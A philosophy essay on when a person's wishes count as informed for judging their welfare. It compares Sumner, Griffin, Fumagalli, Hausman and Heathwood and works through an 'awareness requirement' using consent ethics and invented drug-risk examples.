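It matters whether the person learns the missing facts one at a time or all together. Suppose the drug is harmless in the long run, although nobody has run long-term trials. The mistaken patient, who believes trials showed it to be safe, might give up her wish if she learned only that there were no trials. She might want the drug again if she also learned that it is harmless. The unaware patient, who has never thought about long-term effects, could react in the same way. The aware patient would still want the drug, since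 she already knows there were no trials. If the facts come one at a time, she may be the only one of the three whose wish passes the test.

But that version of the test can disqualify a wish because the person would give it up on learning some of the missing facts, even if they would return to it on learning the rest. It seems better to consider all the missing facts at once. The three patients' wishes then either all pass or all fail, as they do on a full-information account.

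The two approaches still differ, because Sumner's test starts from an attitude the person already has. A fully informed counterpart might want pineapple on behalf of someone who has never tasted it. Sumner's test can confirm or disqualify an existing wish, but if the person has no wish for pineapple, it cannot supply one.

### Informed by luck

If the drug is harmless, the unaware patient's wish counts as informed even though she never asked about long-term effects and could not say why the drug is safe. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being: What Matters Beyond the Mental?*, points out that under Sumner's condition a fact can affect a person's welfare without her knowing it. One patient might choose the drug after a week of reading and another because she likes its name. If nothing they could learn would change either patient's mind, both wishes count as informed. The aware patient's wish does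 not count as informed if the drug turns out to destroy her liver, even though she has been careful throughout.

Sumner has a reason to accept this, because he wants a person's judgement to reflect her own priorities and to be about her life as it really is. If all the facts would have left the patient's wish as it was, the wish already suits both her priorities and the drug. Learning the facts would give her better grounds for confidence without improving the wish. This is a good reason to rely on her wish when the question is what benefits her. "Informed" is still an odd word for it, and "stable" would be more accurate. A doctor who has to disclose the risks of a treatment cannot skip them just because the patient would have agreed anyway.

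A patient also cannot rely on the test to find out whether her own wish is informed. The aware patient knows that her wish may fail, because she can say that she would keep it if the drug proved harmless and drop it if the drug destroyed the liver. The mistaken patient will confidently conclude that hers passes. The unaware patient cannot apply the test to the long-term effects, because she would have to think of them to ask whether learning about them would change her mind, and then she would no longer be unaware. She could ask whether *anything* might change her mind, but she could ask that about every wish she has, and she still would not know what to find out.

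Petersen condenses Sumner's requirement into a simpler rule, that a person's happiness must not rest on false beliefs. If the businessman finds out about the deception and says that his life was great anyway, his happiness passes Sumner's test but fails Petersen's rule, because false beliefs caused much of it. The rule can also miss unawareness. The unaware patient may have no false beliefs about the drug's long-term effects, so the rule would not exclude her wish even if the drug were going to destroy her liver.

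Petersen doubts that the information requirement is right. In his example, someone points a toy gun at a passer-by's head, counts to ten and walks away. The passer-by would not have been terrified if he had known the gun was a toy, so Sumner's theory seems to imply that his terror was not bad for him, which is hard to believe. The example is a stronger objection to a theory about experiences than to one about wishes. The passer-by wanted not to be terrified and would still want that after learning that the gun was a toy, so his terror frustrated an informed wish.

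Petersen also objects that people can react differently to the same information at different times, and it is unclear which reaction should count. This objection applies to wishes too. The businessman might call his life a farce on the day he learns the truth and look back on it fondly ten years later. Sumner says there is no right answer about how people should react in retrospect, and that it is up to them. But that leaves the test without a definite result. A patient who hears about a small risk may be horrified tonight and untroubled next week, and no further fact about the drug explains the difference.

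Sumner does not expect information to correct everything, either. He thinks exploited people who have learned to be content with very little may lack autonomy rather than information, and he adds a separate requirement for them. Hawkins argues in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that this requirement cannot serve its purpose.

### Appreciating what one wants

A person can know all the facts and still want something that seems worthless. In his entry *Happiness* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), James Griffin discusses Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. The man accepts that nobody is interested and that the results are useless, and he makes no logical error. Griffin doubts that counting grass would in itself make the man's life better, though it might relieve the tension of a frustrated obsession.

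Griffin concludes that a test of facts and logic is too weak. He calls a desire informed only when a person forms it with a proper appreciation of the nature of its object. Skelton (2011), in *GRIFFIN, James Patrick (1933- )*, explains that the person must avoid logical errors and have the relevant facts, though not necessarily all of them. They also need "insight and subtle, perspicuous concepts". Someone could know many facts about friendship, for example, without seeing what is good about having a friend. Griffin therefore requires less information than Railton does but more understanding of it.

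Appreciation also determines how much a desire counts. Griffin measures a desire's strength by where a person ranks it when they appreciate the things they desire, not by its intensity. A person may crave a cigarette more intensely than they want to finish a book, but still rank finishing the book higher once they appreciate what each would add to their life.

This account gives a reason to prefer the aware patient's wish even if the drug is harmless. She sees the option as it is, quick relief with unknown long-term effects, while the unaware patient sees only the quick relief. If appreciating an option includes appreciating how uncertain it is, the unaware patient has missed part of what she is choosing. Griffin's definition does not settle whether it includes this, since someone might say that the uncertainty is a feature of our knowledge and not of the drug.

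Griffin acknowledges a drawback of the account. Once a desire has to reflect a proper appreciation of its object, the fact that someone has the desire matters much less, and the nature of the object matters much more. Griffin names the things that informed people would want, including deep personal relations, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment and autonomy. Skelton asks about a person who is simply unmoved by accomplishment. Griffin answers that accomplishment is valuable for everyone, and that anyone who fails to see this lacks understanding.

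Skelton objects that this makes the theory as insensitive to individuals as the objective lists that Griffin rejected. Griffin lets a person's tastes and abilities affect the balance of goods in their life, and even allows that autonomy might make someone so anxious that they would be better off without it. But he does not let individual differences affect which goods are on the list, and Skelton finds it arbitrary to let them affect the balance but not the list. Information also cannot serve as a neutral test if indifference to accomplishment is enough to show that a person lacks understanding, because nobody could then tell whose wishes are informed without first knowing what is worth wanting.

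Shemmer makes a similar point against Griffin more briefly. If it is reasonable to desire only what is good, a theory needs an independent idea of the good, and he thinks the history of philosophy is full of failed attempts to find one. He says that philosophers from Hobbes onward despaired at these failures and so explained the good in terms of desire. Griffin can reply that earlier failures do not show that the project is hopeless, and in his encyclopedia entry he readily goes on to list goods. Even so, Shemmer is right that such a theory can no longer explain what is good for people by what they want.

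### Accurate but incomplete

Fumagalli proposes moderate conditions on information and consistency to try to avoid both requiring full information and relying on a list of goods. He defends them mainly on the practical ground that people tend to do better by satisfying preferences that meet these conditions than by satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. Ill-informed preferences can defeat a person's own goals, and inconsistent ones can cost money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A may pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less money. Fumagalli accepts that there are exceptions.

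He also thinks economists can often work out these preferences. They can ask factual questions to see whether people understand a choice, track people's eyes to see which options they look at, and find out which choices people would make again. In experiments he cites, people were willing to revise intransitive choices once they noticed the problem. If a person would pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how it is presented, an economist can at least give an upper and a lower limit.

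These methods would help with some kinds of ignorance more than others. A factual question about the trials would expose the mistaken patient's error and might alert the unaware patient to an issue she had missed. But somebody has to think of the question first. If neither the patient nor the economist has ever wondered whether the drug might affect her grandchildren, her preference could pass every check.

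Critics object that choosing the checks already involves value judgements. McQuillin and Sugden made this charge against "complete information". There are endless facts about even a sandwich, so anyone who includes the allergens and leaves out the baker's birthday is judging what matters to the person eating it. Including every fact would not solve the problem, because those facts might include the true theory of welfare. Fumagalli reports the complaint that a theory which relies on such knowledge explains very little.

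Fumagalli escapes part of this objection because he does not require complete information. The accuracy of a belief about the drug is mostly a factual matter, but whether the patient has enough accurate beliefs is not. He concedes that attempts to reconstruct informed preferences usually depend on assumptions about welfare. He replies that this is because welfare is a partly evaluative notion, so rival theories face the same difficulty. That is a fair defence against those theories, but it also means that nobody should expect information conditions alone to settle what is good for a person.

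Whether a wish counts as informed can depend on which facts the person must know, as one of Shemmer's examples shows. A man in the mood for an action film goes to see a Bond film. It is a good action film, as he expected, but watching it makes him long for something more subtle, and he has a terrible time. He had accurate information about the film, but not about how he would react to it. Shemmer holds that no information the man could have obtained would have required him to change his mind beforehand. His wish therefore counts as informed on an account that requires only accurate, available information about the options. It fails Sumner's test, provided that the man's own reaction is among the facts he might have learned. The second verdict fits his experience better, but he could not have reached it before buying the ticket.

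### The inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to any attempt to recover the preferences behind people's mistakes. They argue that economists who do this imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent, well-informed preferences that the person's errors hide. There is no psychological evidence that people generally have such preferences, and if the preferences are only hypothetical, it is unclear why they should matter to the actual person's welfare.

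Fumagalli replies that we can ask whether a preference rests on accurate information and fits with other preferences without believing in an inner agent. These conditions do not depend on how the preference came about. He supports this with a choice-based method that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed. In their terms, one option is *unambiguously* better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice varies with something the economist does not consider relevant to welfare, such as the layout of a menu, the method normally leaves open which option is better.

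A made-up example shows how this works. A canteen prints its menu with photographs on some days and without them on others, and a regular customer chooses as follows:

| Dishes available | Menu without photographs | Menu with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Soup and pie | Soup | Pie |
| Soup and stew | Soup | Soup |
| Pie and stew | Pie | Pie |

She never chooses stew when she could have soup or pie, so both are unambiguously better for her than stew. Her choice between soup and pie depends on the photographs, so Bernheim and Rangel can say that her choices do not settle which of the two is better for her. An economist who believed in an inner agent would have to ask which dish that agent really wanted.

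On Bernheim's account, they can sometimes go further by setting aside choices that are demonstrable mistakes. Suppose the photograph shows the pie beside a pudding, and the customer thinks the pudding is included. According to the menu, it costs extra, and if she had read this she would have taken the soup. Because her belief about the pie conflicts with the menu, her choice of pie over soup no longer counts, and the remaining choices make soup unambiguously better for her than pie. This reasoning doesn't assume that she had a complete ranking of dishes in her head. Bernheim thinks that people often put the many aspects of their experience together only when they have to choose.

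This is a good answer to the objection that correcting choices requires an inner agent. It deals less well with ignorance that affects every choice in the same way. If the unaware patient would take the drug however the doctor presented it, the drug counts as unambiguously better for her than going without. Her choices are consistent because the gap in her knowledge never varies. If nobody has any information about the drug's long-term effects, nothing contradicts her picture of it, so her choice isn't a demonstrable mistake either. Bernheim also admits that the method may yield few conclusions when a person's choices are inconsistent nearly everywhere. Someone also still has to decide that photographs are irrelevant to the customer's welfare, and a diner who enjoys choosing from pictures might disagree.

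### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson argue that preferring one thing to another doesn't make it better for a person, whatever conditions the preference meets. On their evidential view, preferences are only evidence of what is good for a person, and information matters because it makes the person a better judge of that.

On this view, a person has enough information when it makes her reliable about the matter at hand, and the amount will vary with the matter, as Fumagalli says it should. If the drug is harmless, the unaware patient is right to want it, but only by luck. Her wish is poor evidence that the drug is good for her, since she would have wanted it just as much if it were dangerous. The aware patient's wish does not show that the drug is safe either, but it does show how she weighs quick relief against an unknown risk, which someone deciding how to treat her would want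 to know.

Fumagalli objects that the evidential view applies less widely than it seems to, and Hausman grants that people often fail to meet its conditions taken together. Some are bad judges of their own good, and others are not pursuing it, like a parent who takes a worse job to stay near a sick child. Fumagalli also asks how anyone could know that preferences are good evidence of welfare without a theory of what welfare is. Hausman answers that people already know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to it, and can use this knowledge while philosophers still disagree about what welfare is. This knowledge is enough to trust most people's preference for a painless treatment over a painful one with the same results, but Fumagalli points out that it is not enough where theories of welfare disagree, for example about whether the deceived businessman was well off.

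### Enough for what?

The evidential view openly relies on some prior idea of what is good for people. The other accounts try to do without one, with mixed success. Choosing a surgeon seems to take more information than choosing a sandwich only because more is at stake, and a person with a severe allergy may need to know more about the sandwich. Judging what is at stake requires a view about what matters.

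The person's own concerns can often supply this view. Sumner suggests this when he limits the relevant information to parts of life that clearly matter to the person. The patient cares about staying alive and free of pain, so facts about her liver are relevant and the colour of the tablets probably is not. Others only have to find out what she cares about and which facts bear on it, without deciding for her that health is good. This definition of "enough" works well for choices of means, and for choices between things whose appeal the person already understands.

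Letting a person's present concerns determine what they need to know works much less well when ignorance has shaped those concerns. The sheltered monk may know everything about the monastery that matters to him, and cooking and gardening may not seem to matter because he has no idea what those lives are like. By this standard, he already knows enough. To say that he does not, one must either claim that he is missing something good or ask what he would care about if he knew more. The first option depends on a view of his good that does not come from his wishes. The second requires an informed counterpart who understands lives he has never considered, which brings back the problems that made a lower standard attractive.

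## Why a person may need to know what they do not know

The sheltered monk does not realise how little he knows about life outside the monastery, so he cannot decide whether to find out more, for example by spending a summer in a kitchen before taking his vows. Similarly, the unaware patient cannot weigh a risk she has never thought of. Perhaps people can lack many answers and still have informed wishes, as long as they know which answers they lack.

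Under the awareness requirement, a wish is informed only if the person knows which relevant questions they cannot answer. A question is relevant if at least one of its possible answers would change the wish. If a person is unaware that they cannot answer such a question, their wish is therefore uninformed, even if the answer would have been reassuring.

No philosopher seems to have defended a general theory on which a person's wishes are informed only if they know what they do not know. The closest views are narrower and concern when a patient's consent is valid or when ignorance excuses someone for doing wrong. Anyone who wants a general argument has to build it from these views and add some steps.

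### What people can do about a gap they know of

A patient who knows that nobody has studied a drug's long-term effects can ask a specialist what the early evidence suggests, wait for a longer study, hedge by taking a low dose and having regular blood tests, or defer to someone whose judgement she trusts. She can also decide that relief now is worth the risk. The unaware patient can't respond to the long-term risk in any of these ways. She might have blood tests for some other reason, but they would be the right tests only by luck. The mistaken patient is no better placed, because she thinks trials have settled the matter.

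An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the drug's relief is worth 10 to the patient, and going without the drug is worth 0. The drug has a 0.3 probability of doing a hidden harm, which would be worth −40 to her. Asking a specialist would settle whether the drug is harmful, and the time and trouble of asking would be worth −1.

- Taking the drug without asking: 10 − (0.3 × 40) = −2
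- Asking first, and taking the drug only if it is harmless: (0.7 × 10) − 1 = 6

A patient who knows that she is missing information about the drug asks about it. If she doesn't know that anything is missing, she thinks the drug is worth 10, takes it, and can expect to do worse than if she had never heard of the drug.

These figures are averages. In seven cases out of ten, the drug is harmless, and the unaware patient gets 10 while the aware patient gets 9, losing 1 to get an answer that changes nothing. In the other three cases, the unaware patient gets −30 and the aware patient gets −1.

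Asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is more than one in thirty, because it lowers the patient's result by 1 but spares her a result of −30 whenever the drug is harmful. But sometimes nobody has the answer. Suppose nobody does, and the probability of harm is only 0.1. Taking the drug then has an expected value of 10 − (0.1 × 40) = 6, which is better than going without, so both patients take it. They run the same risk for the same expected benefit. Only the aware patient has accepted that risk, since she thought about it and decided that the relief was worth it, while the unaware patient does not know the risk is there.

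| Probability of harm | Can anyone answer the question? | Aware patient | Unaware patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Asks first: 6 | Takes the drug: −2 |
| 0.3 | No | Goes without: 0 | Takes the drug: −2 |
| 0.1 | Yes | Asks first: 8 | Takes the drug: 6 |
| 0.1 | No | Takes the drug: 6 | Takes the drug: 6 |

Knowing about the gap improves the patient's prospects in the first three rows but not in the last. Anyone who still thinks the aware patient's wish is better in the last row needs a reason that does not depend on her prospects.

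### Error and suspended judgement

Work on consent offers such a reason, because it has to explain how people can agree to take experimental drugs. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) points out that the purpose of a trial is to discover new facts about a treatment's safety and efficacy. If valid consent required knowing those facts, nobody could validly consent to the first trial of any treatment.

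The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent describes a proposal by Arnon Keren and Ori Lev that comes close to an awareness requirement. They hold that patients with a poor grasp of a treatment can still give valid consent if they know their grasp is poor and so withhold judgement. They contrast error with "suspending ignorance", in which a person has considered a question and believes neither answer. A patient who knows her grasp is poor is in this state, and she can take her ignorance into account when she decides. A person in error cannot take the error into account, because nobody can hold a belief while knowing it is false. Keren and Lev conclude that error often invalidates consent and suspending ignorance does not, so valid consent requires much less knowledge than the standard account suggests.

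The distinction makes a large practical difference. In a survey of American cancer patients that Millum and Bromwich cite, 29 per cent of trial participants wrongly agreed that research had already proved the treatment under study to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. If valid consent requires understanding that this had not been proved, neither group gave valid consent. If Keren and Lev are right, those who were unsure may well have given it, and the problem lies with those who were mistaken. Even some of the mistaken participants may have given valid consent, because an error may not invalidate consent when the person's decision does not depend on it.

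This only partly supports the awareness requirement. Keren and Lev defend the consent of people who recognise their ignorance. They leave aside people who have never considered the question, and admit that their explanation does not seem to cover them. But the explanation suggests that these people's consent is doubtful. If the aware patient's consent is valid because she can take her ignorance into account, that reason does not apply to a patient who is unaware of hers.

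It can also be hard to tell unawareness from error. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, discusses a case from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis that once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would never knowingly store a dictator's former property, but she agrees because she doesn't know the skis' history. Taylor describes her both as ignorant of this history and as mistakenly believing that the skis are the sort of thing she is willing to store. Both descriptions seem right. Someone who never asks a question often acts as if she had answered it, and the unaware patient may likewise be assuming that her drug is safe. If Courtney had thought "I have no idea who owned these" and agreed anyway, she would have much less reason to complain when she learned the truth.

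Some philosophers deny that even error matters this much. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a minimal view, on which people need to understand only that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to, meaning how their agreement changes what the other person may do to them. In one of the paper's cases, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and joins an early trial of an experimental vaccine. His doctor carefully explains the risks. When she asks a week later whether they worry him, he is surprised to hear of any, because he is sure that a doctor would only offer him something safe. If he understood that he was allowing her to inject him with the vaccine, he seems to meet all three conditions. Anyone who defends an awareness requirement for consent has to reject this view.

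Dougherty does reject it in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*. He holds that consent is invalid when it results from the person not being in a good enough position to give it. Being in a good enough position may require more help than the other party can offer, so consent can be invalid even when nobody is at fault. This leaves room for an awareness requirement, although Dougherty does not propose one. When the probability of harm is 0.3 and a specialist can say whether the drug is harmful, the aware patient is in a much better position to decide than the unaware patient, even before either knows the answer.

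### Ignorance as an excuse

The philosopher Rik Peels reaches a related conclusion about blame. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) sets out his account with two of his examples. In the first, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate. A maniac has poisoned it, but the father has no reason to suspect this, so he is not to blame. In the second, he has heard on the news that someone is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood. He notices that the bar is open, but his family often leaves bars open, so he gives it to her anyway. He is partly to blame, though less than if he had known about the poison.

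Peels concludes that ignorance can fully excuse someone who believes the opposite of the truth or has never considered the question, but can at most partly excuse someone who has considered it and suspended judgement. The first two cases are the main forms of second-order ignorance, and the third is recognised ignorance.

Kubyshkina and colleagues express this in a logic of possible worlds. From any world w, a person has access to certain worlds, which represent what they regard as possibly true. If φ is a statement such as "the chocolate is poisoned", and Iφ means that the person is excusably ignorant that φ, then:

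Iφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at w and φ is not true at any other world accessible from w.

The logic has a third truth value, "neither true nor false", for statements the person has not considered. So "not true" covers both a father who is sure that the chocolate is safe and one who has never thought about poison. After the news bulletin, the father has access to a world in which the chocolate is poisoned, and the formula no longer holds. He still does not know whether this bar is poisoned, but he no longer has a full excuse.

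The father learns from the bulletin that there is a question he cannot answer, as the unaware patient would from a warning about missing studies. If he then hands over the chocolate, he knowingly takes a risk. So does the patient if she then takes the drug, though the risk is to herself and she may not be to blame for anything. It would be odd to say that someone has accepted a risk if they have a complete excuse for taking it. This link between excuse and acceptance seems natural, though it is not part of Peels's account.

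The comparison with excuses fails when a person's ignorance is their own fault. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ignorance and Blame* (2019) explains one common view, that blameless ignorance excuses because it is unreasonable to expect people to avoid a wrong they blamelessly know nothing about. A person who puts arsenic in someone's tea because of ignorance they could easily have avoided is not excused. So whether ignorance excuses depends on how the person came to be ignorant. But an unaware patient who threw away the leaflet knows no more about the drug than one who never received it. She may have to bear the consequences because she had a fair chance to find out, but that does not mean she accepted the risk or that her wish was informed. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding who has to answer for a risk than for deciding which wishes are informed.

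### From consent to wishes

With these pieces in place, the argument for the awareness requirement can take the following form:

1. A person who recognises a relevant gap can take it into account by asking, waiting, hedging, deferring or accepting the risk.
2. A person who does not recognise the gap can do none of these things about it.
3. A person accepts a risk only if they could take it into account.
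4. A wish is informed only if the person, in acting on it, would be accepting the relevant risks.
5. So a wish is not informed if the person is in second-order ignorance about a relevant question.

The first step is close to what Keren and Lev say about suspended judgement. The second follows from what they say about error, but applying that to unawareness is a reconstruction. The third is also a reconstruction, which combines their account of consent with Peels's account of excuse. The fourth extends the argument from consent to wishes in general, and none of these writers offers anything like it.

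The fourth step is also the easiest to doubt. Consent gives someone permission, so it makes sense to ask which risks the permission covers, but a wish need not give anyone permission. A defender could reply that "informed" should mean the same thing for consent and wishes, since people want their wishes to guide what others do for them. This reply is reasonable for a request to a doctor, but much less so for a private hope.

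### How much awareness to require

Even if the argument works, it does not show how much people must know about their own ignorance. The most demanding version requires them to know about every relevant gap in their knowledge. An objection to this version is that everyone has gaps they do not know about. A woman who accepts a job may never have wondered whether her new manager is about to resign, and it would be absurd to call every wish like hers uninformed.

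Many gaps in a person's knowledge are not relevant to their decision. Chwang, in *A Puzzle about Consent in Research and in Practice*, describes a doctor who treats mild dehydration with whichever of two equally good fluids is closer to hand. The patient does not know that there was a choice, or that she is missing this information, but this hardly undermines her consent. Chwang argues that valid consent requires disclosure of a piece of information only if it might affect the patient's decision, whether or not she is curious about it. Someone about to have their gallbladder removed may have no interest in the risks until the doctor mentions them, but the doctor must still do so.

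The same limit works for gaps. The missing studies matter, but the choice between the fluids does not. Some relevant questions have never occurred to anyone, though, and listing every relevant question would be almost as hard as listing every relevant fact. The requirement is more realistic if it covers only the gaps a person could discover with reasonable effort. It would then include the missing studies, but not a possible effect on the patient's grandchildren that no scientist has thought of.

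Even this narrower version could leave people understanding less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consent, forms that disclose every very serious risk can grow so long that people understand them less well. Listing the open questions too would make the forms even longer.

Another objection is that the requirement starts a regress. If people must know that they do not know, perhaps they must also know that they know this, and so on without end. The reason for the requirement blocks this. Knowing that nobody has studied the drug allows the patient to ask about it. If she also reflects that she knows this, she gains no further option, and asking first is still worth 6. (It would be no use telling people to identify their own second-order ignorance question by question, since one proof suggests that nobody can know of a specific case of it.)

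A more troublesome problem is that the patient also needs some idea of how much the gap matters, and she can be wrong about that without suspecting it. Suppose she knows that there are no long-term studies but puts the probability of harm at 0.02. She will value taking the drug at 9.2 and asking first at 8.8, so she will not ask. If the true probability is 0.3, she does just as badly as the unaware patient, even though she knew about the gap. A defender could also require her to have a reasonable estimate, but that means requiring accurate information, which is already part of a sufficient-information account.

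A weaker version requires people to know only that there is something relevant they don't know. Anyone with a little humility can meet this requirement, and it resembles a rule that lawyers already use. According to LSU Law Center's *Unknowable Risks*, patients may take on unknown risks themselves under three conditions. The risk must be unknown, or so improbable that nobody knows the treatment causes it. The patient must have heard that the disclosed risks are not the only possible ones. The medical reason for the treatment must be sound.

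Ordinary life has similar cases. Dougherty argues that it seems possible to consent to a surprise without understanding even the basic nature of what will happen. Someone who says yes to a mystery birthday outing knows that she is missing something important, and not knowing is part of what she wants. But she also knows who planned the outing and can probably rule out anything very unpleasant, whereas a patient offered a new drug has no such assurance.

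This is why a general warning often changes little. Suppose a clinic tells every patient that "there may be unknown risks", whatever the drug. If the probability of hidden harm averages 0.02 across all its drugs, a patient who hears the warning has good reason to take hers without asking questions, even if the probability for her drug is 0.3. The warning is true but gives her no reason to think her drug is riskier than the others. Keren and Lev make a similar point about error. If knowing that people in general make mistakes were enough, a lesson in the theory of knowledge would qualify any patient to consent to treatment. "Nobody has followed patients for longer than a year" is a much better warning, because a patient can use it to decide what to ask.

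Millum and Bromwich use two cases to show that a general warning can also mean different things depending on what the person giving it knows. In both, a researcher is testing a drug with risks A, B, C and D. In the first case, she knows only about A and B. In the second, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. Both times she tells the participant about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks, and he understands everything she says. His consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second, although he is aware of the same things in both. Millum and Bromwich explain the difference by the purpose of disclosure, which is mainly to prevent a kind of illegitimate control over the other person's decision. The cases show that awareness is not enough for valid consent, but they do not refute the awareness requirement, since the participant meets its weaker version both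 times. The legal rule gives the same result, because the researcher knows about risk C in the second case.

The weakest version requires only that people would admit a gap if someone pointed it out. They don't have to keep a list of open questions, so unknown gaps are no objection, and no regress begins. But some gaps are easier to point out than others. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance* discusses Peels's later book, which divides unawareness into several kinds. Some people have never considered a fact but would agree to it at once if they did. Others could consider the question but would need more evidence to form a belief. Others lack the concepts or abilities to consider it at all. Taylor gives the example of an eighteenth-century surgeon with no concept of sterilisation, who could hardly admit that he did not know how to sterilise his operating theatre.

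The unaware patient is an easier case. If her doctor mentioned the missing studies, she would probably say that she had never thought about them, so she meets this version of the requirement. But if nobody mentions them, she takes the drug and can still expect −2. The doctor therefore has an excellent reason to mention them, but meeting the requirement does not mean that the patient is already informed.

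| What the person must know or be willing to do | Aware patient | Mistaken patient | Unaware patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know each relevant gap she could reasonably find out about | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Know that there is some relevant gap | Passes | Passes if she has taken in a general warning | Passes if she has taken in a general warning |
| Admit a gap when someone points it out | Passes | Depends on how open she is to correction | Probably passes |

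Only the narrowed version of the first requirement reliably separates the aware patient from the other two. It is also the only one that fits the argument, which relies on people being able to do something about the particular gap in their knowledge.

### Her good and her authority

When the probability of harm is 0.3, the aware patient can expect to do better than the unaware patient because she asks. But somebody else could ask for her. If the unaware patient's doctor checks with the specialist and prescribes the drug only if it is harmless, the patient does just as well without learning that there was a question. Awareness is useful because it helps a patient avoid harm, and a patient who lacks it is no worse off if no harm occurs.

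Awareness can even do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes the nocebo effect, in which a patient who expects a bad outcome develops matching symptoms. Most philosophers who discuss it support withholding some information when a severe and unavoidable nocebo effect is predictable.

When the probability is 0.1 and nobody has an answer, the two patients have the same prospects. But if the drug later damages their livers, the aware patient will have known this might happen and chosen to take it anyway. The unaware patient can say that nobody gave her that choice, and if her doctor knew about the missing studies, she has a serious complaint. Their decisions differ in authority, meaning how far each can make the risk the patient's own and permit the doctor to go ahead.

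Someone might object that running one's own life is itself part of a good life. Griffin includes autonomy among the things that make life better, and the aware patient seems to have a little more of it. But if her life goes better because autonomy is good for her, it doesn't follow that the drug does her more good or that her wish for it counts for more. Taylor would also deny that she has more autonomy, since he argues that neither ignorance nor false belief compromises autonomy by itself. In one of his examples, a doctor lies about the sexual side effects of a blood pressure drug so that a patient will take it. Taylor thinks the patient loses autonomy because the doctor is controlling his decision. He thinks ignorance can still undermine consent, which has stricter requirements. If he is right, the unaware patient can decide with full autonomy and still not give the doctor valid consent.

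Awareness also matters more for some uses of that authority than for others. A competent patient's refusal binds doctors even when it rests on a simple misunderstanding, so she need not be aware of what she doesn't know. Nor does knowing what is unknown about a bad treatment make it acceptable. Under the legal rule on unknown risks, a patient does not assume the risks of a treatment that her doctor was negligent to recommend, however detailed the form she signed. The awareness requirement is most plausible when someone is about to run a serious risk and others want to treat the choice as that person's own, as with Mill's man who starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe.

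Many wishes don't involve giving anyone permission or taking on a risk. A father may hope that his daughter will move back to her home town without ever having wondered whether she would be happy there. If she would be miserable, and he would no longer want her to come once he knew, that is a good reason to discount his wish. But if she would be happy, it is hard to see why never having considered the question should count against his wish.

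## Why ignorance may not disqualify a wish

If the daughter would be happy back in her home town, her father's wish for her return seems no worse just because he never considered whether she would be. Some philosophers think that ignorance never counts against a wish in itself. On the actual-desire theory, people are well off to the extent that they get what they actually want, however little they know about it. This is a minority view. Murphy (1999) defends it in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, but observes that desire theorists seem to agree that a person's actual desires are the wrong ones to count.

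The obvious difficulty is the case of a thirsty man who wants to drink from a polluted river. If his wish counts as it is, it seems drinking the water must be good for him.

### Good in itself and bad overall

Heathwood (2005), in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that getting something can be bad for a person in two ways. It is bad *in itself* if a life that contains it is worse than an otherwise identical life that lacks it. It is bad *all things considered* if the person's life would have been better without it.

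Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose the man wants to quench his thirst within the hour, and that doing so adds 6 to his welfare, while failing to do so subtracts 6. Over the next three days he will want to eat, sleep and work as usual, which adds 5 a day if he can and subtracts 5 a day if he can't. If he drinks, he will be too ill to do any of these things.

| Period | What he wants | If he drinks | If he does not drink |
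|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | To quench his thirst | +6 | −6 |
| Next three days | To eat, sleep and work as usual | −15 | +15 |
| Total | | −9 | +9 |

Drinking leaves him 12 points better off at the end of the first hour but 18 points worse off by the end of the third day. The actual-desire theory, which counts only desires he really has, therefore also implies that he should not have drunk from the river.

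Calling the man's desire to drink defective could mean that satisfying it was bad all things considered, which the theory accepts, or that satisfying it was bad in itself, which Heathwood denies. If the man had been going to die of something else at the end of the hour, before the illness began, he would have been better off spending that hour with his thirst quenched. An account that gives his desire no weight because he was misinformed has trouble explaining why.

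Counting a person's actual wishes also doesn't require assuming that whatever they now want most is best for them. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto themselves to save five strangers. They do what they most want, but a desire theorist can still say it was bad for them, because they lose all the satisfied desires the rest of their life would have contained.

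The total includes desires that the person has not formed yet, which is how the theory deals with unawareness. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman about Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum. Even if she has never considered being eaten by a dinosaur, it would be bad for her if this one came to life and ate her, because she would immediately form very strong desires that being eaten would frustrate.

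Desires that disappear are no harder to handle. Sidgwick noticed that what people long for can turn out to be "mere dust and ashes" once they have it, and he thought a full forecast would solve the problem. Heathwood instead counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still wants the thing while getting it. The man who starts longing for a subtler film halfway through the Bond film no longer wants what he is watching, so watching it does him no good. The theory gets this case right even if he did not foresee the change.

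The sheltered monk is a more interesting case because he never stops wanting the life he has. If he would want more things as a cook, and get them, a cook's life would be better for him even though he has no wish for it now. This comparison does not need an informed counterpart who has lived as both a monk and a cook, the idea that worried Sobel in 1994, because each life's total comes from the desires it contains. The monk's advisers may find it very hard to work out those totals in advance, but that does not count against the definition of his good.

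### Whether subjectivists need to idealise

Eden Lin reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize*. Subjectivists about welfare, of whom desire theorists are the best known, hold that things are good for people because people have favourable attitudes towards them. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, attributes the same position to Lin and Heathwood. On this view, misinformed desires count like any others, but a person's other desires will often outweigh them, because acting on misinformation tends to frustrate those other desires. The wish to drink from the river does not have to be excluded, since other desires outweigh it anyway.

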